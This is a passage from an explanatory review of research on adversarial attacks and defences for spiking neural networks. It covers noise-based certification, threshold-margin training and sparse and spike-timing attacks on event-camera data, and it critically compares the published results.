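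| 100 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

Fewer steps add noise, which enlarges the certified radius only if the network can still classify the image. With one step, every brightness value becomes a single random 0 or 1, and the network would have to label that pattern correctly in 99.97% of runs to certify the full 8/255. About 300 runs must all give the same label before a user can be 95% confident that p exceeds 99%. The certificate applies to the majority label, not the label from any single run.

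The results from 2020 fit this pattern. When Sharmin and colleagues reduced the spiking VGG5 from 150 steps to 50, its accuracy under transferred FGSM perturbations rose by about 5 points and its clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5%. They attribute the gain to coarser inputs, but the extra noise from running fewer steps could equally explain it. Converted networks, which ran for 300 to 2,000 steps and so received little noise, gained almost nothing when the number of steps was reduced. Rounding the pixels to four brightness levels instead of sixteen raised the converted network's accuracy from about 21% to 28%, but a conventional network's inputs can be rounded too.

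The loss of clean accuracy is clearer on larger images. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a spiking VGG16 on ImageNet with direct encoding and with a random encoding designed to smooth the output in this way. The random encoding lowered clean accuracy from 57.9% to 47.5% and raised accuracy under seven-step PGD from 0.01% to 13.8%. These results apply to particular attacks and do not certify robustness in general. Randomness can also make an attack's gradients less useful, so the gain may not come entirely from a more stable classifier.

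The certificate does not depend on the type of neuron, so a conventional network that receives the same random zeros and ones and labels them equally reliably gets the same certified radius. Poisson encoding can therefore make a spiking classifier harder to fool, but the improvement comes from the noise in its input.

### Training potentials away from the threshold

A more recent approach changes the neurons themselves. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* starts from the probability that noise flips a neuron. If the potential lies a distance d from the threshold and the noise has standard deviation σ, that probability is

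1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With σ = 0.1, a neuron 0.05 from its threshold flips 31% of the time, and one 0.3 away flips about 0.1% of the time.

The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training loss for every potential that comes within a set distance of the threshold. They increased the penalty during training because a strong penalty at the start stopped the network from learning well. Some neurons stay close to the threshold anyway because the task requires it. The method makes these neurons less sensitive by adding random noise to every neuron's potential, so that a small change in potential alters the chance of a spike instead of creating or removing one outright. With the noise they used, moving a potential near the threshold by 0.01 changes the chance of a spike by only about 0.6 percentage points.

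Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, perturbations of up to 8/255, and a 16-layer spiking network with four time steps. In the table, regularised adversarial training means adversarial training with an added penalty that limits how strongly the network can amplify a perturbation.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
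| Ordinary, with the method | 88.8% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.45% |
| Regularised adversarial | 91.4% | 42.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Regularised adversarial, with the method | 87.3% | 69.2% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 33.1% |

Without adversarial training, the method mostly weakens the gradient. It appears to make the network much more robust to FGSM, but 40 steps of PGD still fool it almost every time, so nearly all the images on which FGSM failed had adversarial examples within the budget that its single step missed.

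The result with adversarial training is more convincing. Accuracy under 40-step PGD more than doubled, while clean accuracy fell by 4 points. But accuracy under attack was still falling as the number of steps increased. It dropped 5 points between 20 and 40 steps, compared with 2 points for the network without the method.

Testing the two parts of the method separately gives a better idea of where the gain comes from. On CIFAR-100, a different network with regularised adversarial training kept 6.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Adding only the distance penalty, which moves potentials away from the threshold, raised accuracy under the weaker FGSM attack from 20.9% to 26.2% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. Adding only the noise raised the PGD figure to 9.1%, and adding both raised it to 9.3%. The noise therefore accounted for almost all of the gain under PGD, and noise inside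 the network can mislead an attacker just as random inputs can.

The researchers addressed this in a separate CIFAR-100 test, in which the attacker averaged the gradient over three runs. They compared their threshold method with one that trains for sparse gradients, combining each with adversarial training. After 7 steps of Auto-PGD, the threshold method scored 18.9% and the sparse-gradient method 14.5%. After 40 steps, the scores were 7.5% and 7.2%, still above the 3.6% for plain adversarial training. More runs per step, or more steps, might have reduced these figures further.

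### Wider margins or weaker gradients

The theory behind the method does not decide between the two. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* bounds the largest change that an attack of size ε can cause in the network's output f:

‖f(x + εδ) − f(x)‖₂² ≤ ε²·‖J(x)‖₂² + smaller terms.

The Jacobian J(x) lists the slope of every output with respect to every brightness value. The proof assumes that f is continuously differentiable. A spiking network with direct encoding has slopes of zero at almost every image, so if the bound applied to it, hardly any small perturbation could have an effect. The argument replaces the true slopes with surrogate ones, which are largest near the threshold. The resulting bound applies to a smooth substitute for the network, and the proof does not limit how far the real network can differ from that substitute.

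A second theorem in the same paper does not use derivatives. It treats the network as linear within each region where the spikes stay the same, and bounds the output change by the steepest of these linear pieces. But in the networks that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, the output is constant within each region and changes only in jumps at its border. The bound includes only the slopes, which are zero, and omits the jumps.

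Jiang and colleagues developed a closely related method. They use a triangular surrogate, which gives a neuron no slope at all if its potential is more than a distance γ from the threshold. Their training reduces the share of potentials inside that range. If the potentials' distances from the threshold follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the share is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/s) − Φ((μ − γ)/s).

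A network can lower Ω without becoming any more robust. If μ = −1, s = 1 and γ = 1, 48% of the potentials are inside the range. Training can double every neuron's distance from the threshold by doubling the incoming weights and adjusting the bias. In a network with one time step, every neuron still fires for exactly the same images after this change, so the decision boundary doesn't move. But μ is now −2 and s is 2, so only 24% of the potentials have a surrogate slope, and the attacker can use only half as many neurons as before.

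Real training may combine this rescaling with useful changes. Jiang and colleagues measured the potentials in two layers during training and found that their method lowered the mean and increased the spread. Rescaling would increase the spread, but this result does not rule out other changes.

Their results resemble those of the threshold method. On the same 16-layer design with four time steps, their training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 18.8% to 45.8% under FGSM and from about 0% to 8.4% under seven-step PGD. Combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under the same PGD attack from 19.9% to 38.1%. The threshold method with ordinary adversarial training reached 42.5% under seven steps but only 20.1% under 40, so accuracy under a seven-step attack is a poor estimate of accuracy under a longer one.

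Jiang and colleagues also tested random noise, which doesn't use gradients and so can't be weakened by inaccurate ones. Gaussian noise of strength 0.1 lowered a baseline network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.8% to 24.7%, but their network's only from 70.4% to 53.0%. This is the best evidence that such training does move the decision boundary.

The decision boundary may not move very far from the image. If the boundary is nearly flat and 0.1 is the standard deviation on the usual brightness scale, the noise typically pushes an image about 0.1 towards the boundary or away from it. An image needs an L2 margin of perhaps 0.2 to withstand this noise, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push it up to 1.74 in the worst direction. Doubling or tripling the margins could therefore greatly improve resistance to noise and still leave nearly every image open to a good attack.

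### Sparse gradients without a defence

Some networks have sparse gradients without any special training. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* tested SEW ResNets that had no defence and encoded each image as weighted spikes over ten time steps. On CIFAR-10, the 50-layer version kept 40.6% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 22.7% in earlier work for a spiking network with regularised adversarial training.

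This comparison is flawed because clean accuracy was 73.3% for the undefended network and 92.7% for the defended one. The result also conflicts with *Attacking the Spike*, where attacks with a suitable surrogate fooled an undefended SEW ResNet on 92% of images. The two results could both be right because the input encodings differed, but when an undefended network seems to beat a defended one, the result needs testing with stronger attacks before anyone accepts it.

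The researchers made the gradient less sparse by replacing max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on the largest value in a small patch and sends the gradient only to the neuron that produced it, while average pooling spreads the gradient over the whole patch. With average pooling, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.6% to 33.3% and clean accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.3%.

They conclude that sparse gradients protect the network, but replacing max pooling with average pooling also changes what the network computes. Suppose two of the four neurons in a patch fire. If one of them stops, the maximum is still 1, while the average drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If none of the four fire and one starts, the maximum jumps from 0 to 1, while the average rises only to 0.25. Max pooling absorbs some flips and magnifies others, so the drop in PGD accuracy could reflect a real difference in margins,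 an easier search, or both. A transfer test could help separate these explanations. If perturbations made for the average-pooling version fooled the max-pooling version more often than perturbations made with its own gradient, the sparse gradient would have been keeping PGD from finding adversarial examples.

### Against the best conventional networks

CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255 is the standard test for both kinds of network, so published robust accuracies can look comparable across studies. In 2018, a conventional network with adversarial training kept 47% accuracy against the attack by Athalye and colleagues. Newer conventional networks do considerably better on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with the same set of strong attacks.

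No spiking network described here reaches 47% accuracy under a reasonably long attack. The threshold method reached 33% after 40 steps. The most robust spiking network in *Attacking the Spike* still classified about 29% of all images correctly, given its clean accuracy of 66.8% and an attack success rate of 56%. The main network that Wang and colleagues re-evaluated in 2026 classified about 12% correctly. Each of these figures is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack.

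The gap doesn't prove that spikes make a network easier to fool. The threshold method's adversarial training used perturbations of at most 2/255, a quarter of the test budget, computed in only two steps. Jiang and colleagues trained in the same way. The networks also differ in size, clean accuracy and training effort, and researchers have spent much longer improving adversarial training for conventional networks. The small training budget cannot fully explain the gap, since the network that Wang and colleagues re-evaluated was trained at the full 8/255.

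To isolate the effect of spiking, a study would train one design twice, once with ReLUs and once with spiking neurons, on the same images and at the same budget. It would then attack each version as thoroughly as possible, including with perturbations made for the other, and report results at matched clean accuracy. The 2020 experiments by Sharmin and colleagues come closest to this. They compared the same architectures at nearly equal clean accuracy, but used seven-step attacks and no adversarial training. Under those attacks, both kinds of network lost nearly all their accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the difference between them was at most 3 points.

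## When the input itself consists of spikes

Some spiking networks receive data that already consists of spikes, usually from an event camera. Each pixel of an event camera works independently. When the light reaching it rises or falls by enough, it sends an event that gives the pixel's position, the time and the direction of the change. A scene in which nothing moves therefore produces no output. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) lists low power consumption and timing accurate to microseconds as the advantages of these cameras.

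Researchers usually divide a recording into time bins before giving it to a network. A binary grid has a 1 wherever a pixel reported at least one event of a given direction in a given bin, and a 0 everywhere else. An integer grid stores the number of events instead. Three datasets appear in most studies. N-MNIST shows handwritten digits filmed by a moving event camera, DVS-Gesture shows 11 classes of hand and arm gestures, and CIFAR10-DVS is an event version of CIFAR-10. With 128 × 128 pixels, two directions and ten time bins, the grid for a DVS-Gesture recording has 327,680 entries.

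### Counting changes

An entry in a binary grid can only change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so every perturbation has an L∞ norm of 1, and a budget of 8/255 would allow no change. The L2 norm is the square root of the number of changed entries, so it ranks perturbations in the same order as the count. The margin of a recording is therefore the smallest number of entries an attacker has to change to alter the label.

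Finding that number requires a discrete search. Testing every single change to a gesture recording takes 327,680 runs of the network, and testing every pair of changes takes about 54 billion. In 2018, Alireza Bagheri, Osvaldo Simeone and Bipin Rajendran did some of the earliest work on attacking spiking networks. They studied attacks on probabilistic networks, whose neurons fire at random with a probability that depends on their input. Büchel and colleagues classify this method as a brute-force search that uses rules of thumb to narrow the options, and say that such searches scale badly, especially when the input has a time dimension.

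Gradients narrow the search much faster, but they describe the effect of very small changes, and an entry in a binary grid can only switch between 0 and 1. A gradient that calls for an increase is useless if the entry is already 1. Even when the change is possible, following the gradient can lead to the wrong entry. Suppose one silent entry feeds a neuron at a potential of 0.98 with a weight of 0.05, and another feeds a neuron at 0.40 with a weight of 0.50. Both neurons have a threshold of 1, and a spike from either would do the same damage. The arctangent surrogate with α = 2 gives the entries scores of about 0.05 and 0.11, so the second ranks higher. But an event there only raises its neuron's potential to 0.90, while an event at the first entry raises its neuron's potential to 1.03 and makes that neuron fire.

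In 2020, Liang and colleagues handled this mismatch by using random sampling to convert the continuous gradient into whole spikes and constructing an artificial gradient where the real one had vanished. Büchel and colleagues adapted a sparse version of DeepFool, rounding its result to whole events. Near the decision boundary, DeepFool's steps become so small that no spike changes, and the search stalls. The adapted attack fooled the network on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings without a minimum step size, but on more than 99% with one. The network and its margins were the same in both tests, so the low success rate was due to a failed search.

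### How few events are enough

The attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* uses the gradient to shortlist entries, then runs the network to measure the effect of changing each one. This measurement would expose the error in the example above. The attack then drops any unnecessary changes. The paper compared this attack with the two earlier ones on 100 correctly classified recordings from each collection, using binary grids with ten bins. The table gives the share of recordings on which each attack succeeded and the median number of changed entries.

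| Attack | N-MNIST | DVS-Gesture | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91%, 1,162 entries | 100%, 7,587 entries | 100%, 2,191 entries |
| Büchel and colleagues | 97%, 356 entries | 69%, 1,908 entries | 100%, 491 entries |
| The sparse attack | 100%, 171 entries | 100%, 770 entries | 100%, 303 entries |

The sparse attack still succeeded on 99% of N-MNIST, 82% of CIFAR10-DVS and 52% of gesture recordings when it was limited to changing fewer than 800 entries.

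These counts are upper limits on the margins, since a better search might succeed with fewer changes. They also depend heavily on the set-up. Büchel and colleagues' own tests used a different gesture network and slices of recordings only 200 milliseconds long. Their attack fooled that network on 99.9% of recordings with a median of 200 changes, about a tenth of the number in the table.

The earlier calculation for a single threshold unit with random weights gave about √n/1.6 chosen flips for n inputs. For n = 327,680, that is about 360 flips, or 0.1% of the inputs. The sparse attack's medians on the two larger collections, 303 and 770, are of the same order, although a trained network with many layers differs greatly from one random unit. By the same formula, the percentage should fall as the grid grows. This fits the N-MNIST result, where the grid has only 23,120 entries and the median of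 171 is 0.7% of them.

Büchel and colleagues noticed that their attack often added small clusters of events in important places. They believe this is because the network resists isolated noise scattered over the picture.

### A test on a chip

All of these results come from simulations that advance in time steps. Büchel and colleagues also tested their attack on Speck2b, a prototype chip with 327,000 spiking neurons that update whenever an event arrives instead of in time steps. The chip stores weights with only 8 bits, can drop events when too many arrive at once, and sometimes processes events in a slightly different order.

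The researchers computed perturbations in simulation, using 2-millisecond bins, and converted the added events back into a continuous stream. They left out the removals, which were rare (in the N-MNIST experiment, the attack added 28 events for every one it removed). On 777 gesture recordings, the attack succeeded 88.05% of the time on the chip and 93.28% in simulation. The successful attacks on the chip added a median of 903 events, a 9.3% increase in the number of events in a recording.

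The errors therefore do not come from the simulation's time steps, and they persist despite differences between the simulated network and the real one. But a 9.3% increase is much more noticeable than the changes in the simulations, and the attacker also needed to edit the camera's output event by event.

To test something closer to a real attack, the researchers computed universal patches, which are patterns of events that push any recording towards a chosen label. Someone might produce a patch with a flashing light in view of the camera, though the researchers added the events by computer. In simulation, the success rate ranged from 50% to 99% depending on the chosen gesture. For most gestures, random patches of the same size almost never succeeded, but they produced "right hand wave" 81% of the time and "left hand wave" 77%, so high success rates for those two labels are weak evidence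 that the computed patches work. On the chip, the computed patches succeeded between 5% and 94% of the time. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), by Raptis and Stratigopoulos, covers both universal perturbations and those made for a single input.

### Moving a spike without adding one

An attacker can also change when events occur without changing how many there are. Suppose a neuron with β = 0.5 and θ = 1 receives two spikes, each with a weight of 0.7. The table shows the neuron's potential when the second spike arrives at step 2 and when it arrives at step 3.

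| Step | Potential, spikes at steps 1 and 2 | Potential, spikes at steps 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.05 (fires) | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.875 |

The delay gives the potential more time to leak away, so the neuron does not fire. A unit that summed its input over the whole recording would get 1.4 in both cases, so its output would be the same.

Timing can matter even without a leak. With β = 1, the delayed spike would raise the potential to 1.4 and the neuron would fire at step 3 instead of step 2. But suppose neither positive spike is delayed and the neuron also receives a spike with a weight of −0.7. If the negative spike arrives at step 3, it is too late to stop the neuron from firing at step 2. If it arrives at step 1, it cancels the first positive spike, so the potential never exceeds 0.7 and the neuron doesn't fire.

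Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, built an attack that only changes the timing of spikes. Each spike keeps its pixel and direction, and no two spikes can share an entry. The researchers set three kinds of budget: the furthest any spike may move, the total distance all spikes move, and the number of spikes that move. If an attacker moves three spikes by 1, 1 and 4 time bins, the three measures are 4, 6 and 3. Like a surrogate gradient, the attack uses a smooth approximation to choose how to move the spikes, but it evaluates the network on a real recording with whole spikes in permitted positions.

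The table gives attack success rates on correctly classified DVS-Gesture recordings, represented as binary grids with ten bins. SpikingResformer is a spiking network based partly on vision transformers.

| Network | Any spike may move one bin | 1,000 spikes moved | 2,000 spikes moved | 4,000 spikes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.9% | 27.7% | 67.9% | 98.5% |
| VGGSNN | 96.4% | 55.8% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
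| SpikingResformer | 92.1% | 43.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% |

Yu and colleagues summarise the gesture results as a success rate above 90% from moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. Moving 2,000 spikes, about 1.2% of a recording, raises the success rate above 90% only against SpikingResformer. Moving 4,000, or 2.45% by their count, does so against all three networks. On N-MNIST, where recordings contain far fewer spikes, success rates of 98.5% to 100% took 400 moves, or 14.2% of the spikes.

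Timing should matter more in Yu and colleagues' experiments than in Bu and colleagues', where reordering spikes hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues chose the timing changes deliberately, and used recordings in which the order of events carries information about the movement. Bu and colleagues reordered hidden neurons' spikes at random, in networks that received the same photograph at every step. These differences could explain why the results seem to conflict.

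### Is moving spikes more effective than adding them?

Yu and colleagues compared their attack, which moves spikes, with the sparse attack, which adds or removes them, using the same nominal number of changes. On VGGSNN, moving 2,000 spikes fooled the network on 87.2% of gesture recordings, while adding or removing 2,000 fooled it on 67.1%. But moving a spike changes two entries in the grid, the one it leaves and the one it enters. With 4,000 changed entries each, the rates are 87.2% for moving and 85.0% for adding or removing, and with 2,000 they are 55.8% and 67.1%. On ResNet18, the sparse attack does better with either number of changed entries. Measured by changed entries, moving spikes has no consistent advantage, which is unsurprising because it permits far fewer perturbations.

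Integer grids were harder to attack than binary ones. With 4,000 moves, attacks on VGGSNN using gesture recordings succeeded 67.4% of the time on an integer grid and 98.9% on a binary one, at almost the same clean accuracy. This was despite the attacker having more power per move on the integer grid, where a single move shifts all the events stored in an entry. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on binary grids relies on whether an event is present at all, and that moving an isolated spike switches that signal on or off. The integer grid preserves more of the original information and changes more gradually. The more discrete input was easier to attack, which is further evidence that discreteness does not protect a classifier.

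On integer grids, adversarial training made the timing attack less successful but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Without it, VGGSNN classified 94.8% of clean gestures correctly, and nine versions of the attack had an average success rate of about 51%. Training on retimed recordings lowered that rate to 20%, but clean accuracy fell to 68.8%. Training on ordinary L∞ perturbations, which change the values in the grid, lowered the rate to 31%, with clean accuracy of 64.2%. This gave much of the same protection without using retimed recordings, which suggests that the two kinds of attack partly exploit the same weakness. On binary grids, training on retimed recordings left clean accuracy below 50%.

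### Who would notice?

People can look at an event recording if software turns it into pictures, but in normal use the data go from the camera to a chip. "Imperceptible" then has to mean that some automatic check would miss the change, so whether a perturbation counts as imperceptible depends on which check is used.

Büchel and colleagues base their argument on the number of changed events and on pictures in which an earlier attack adds visibly more of them. The sparse-attack paper uses percentages, and its headline result is an 82% success rate on CIFAR10-DVS after changing 0.24% of the pixels, which is 800 of 327,680 grid entries, many of them empty. By Yu and colleagues' count, a recording in that collection contains roughly 104,000 spikes, so 800 changes are equivalent to about 0.8% of the spikes. That is still small, but for a filter that examines events, the rate of change is about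 three times the headline figure.

Yu and colleagues argue that a monitor that counts events per pixel would detect nothing unusual, because each pixel sends exactly as many events as before. Retiming can still change the statistics of each frame, although they say it does not, because moving a spike from one bin to the next lowers the count in the first bin and raises it in the second. In their gesture example, the attack also tended to delay events that signaled brightening and advance those that signaled darkening, a pattern that a monitor could check for.

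They add that the changes resemble jitter, the small timing errors of real sensors. The coarse time bins weaken this comparison. An N-MNIST recording lasts 300 milliseconds, so ten bins average 30 milliseconds each. If events are spread evenly within a bin, an event must be delayed by an average of 15 milliseconds to reach the next bin, while the camera records time in microseconds. A tiny timing error could only move events that are already near the edge of a bin. With finer bins, smaller shifts can change the network's input, but the attack was also harder on binary grids. For VGGSNN on gesture recordings, the success rate with 4,000 moves fell from 98.9% with ten bins to 13.3% with forty.

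The best evidence of stealth comes from a test with three simple noise filters. One of them replaced recordings 20% of the time with a version averaged over neighbouring time bins. This cut the sparse attack's success rate on VGGSNN from 100% to 33%, but the timing attack's only from 98.5% to 94.7%. The filter also lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 72.6%, which makes it too impractical to use. The test shows that retimed spikes are hard to filter out, but not that they are hard to detect, because a monitor can raise an alarm without altering the recording.

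### Conventional networks can be fooled by timing too

A conventional network can also process event recordings if it receives the time bins as input. Yu and colleagues attacked three spiking networks and three conventional counterparts together on N-MNIST. The table gives success rates on binary grids under three budgets. The last column combines limits of 3 bins per spike, 750 bins in total and 300 moved spikes.

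| Design | Version | Total shift of 500 bins | 300 spikes moved | Combined limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Spiking | 50.9% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| ConvNet | Conventional | 92.6% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| ResNet18 | Spiking | 28.2% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| ResNet18 | Conventional | 96.5% | 90.8% | 71.6% |
| VGG | Spiking | 32.3% | 86.3% | 91.9% |
| VGG | Conventional | 97.1% | 90.0% | 75.6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that timing attacks exploit spiking networks more effectively. Their results under the combined limits support this for two of the three designs, but under the other two budgets the conventional versions were easier to fool every time. The attack also had to work against six networks at once, using exact gradients for some and approximate ones for others, so the differences may partly reflect how well it happened to suit each network. The results do show that networks without spiking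 neurons can also be vulnerable to retimed events.

Classifiers of still images are not vulnerable to changes in timing, because a photograph has no event times to change. This is also true of spiking networks that classify photographs, because direct encoding gives an attacker no input spikes to move and Poisson encoding sets the spike times at random. The vulnerability arises when the input varies over time and the network uses that variation.

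A classifier that first sums each pixel's events over the whole recording would be immune to retiming, whatever neurons it used, because the totals would not change. But it would discard the timing information, which Büchel and colleagues point out a network needs to distinguish clockwise from counterclockwise gestures. An attacker could still fool it by adding or removing events.
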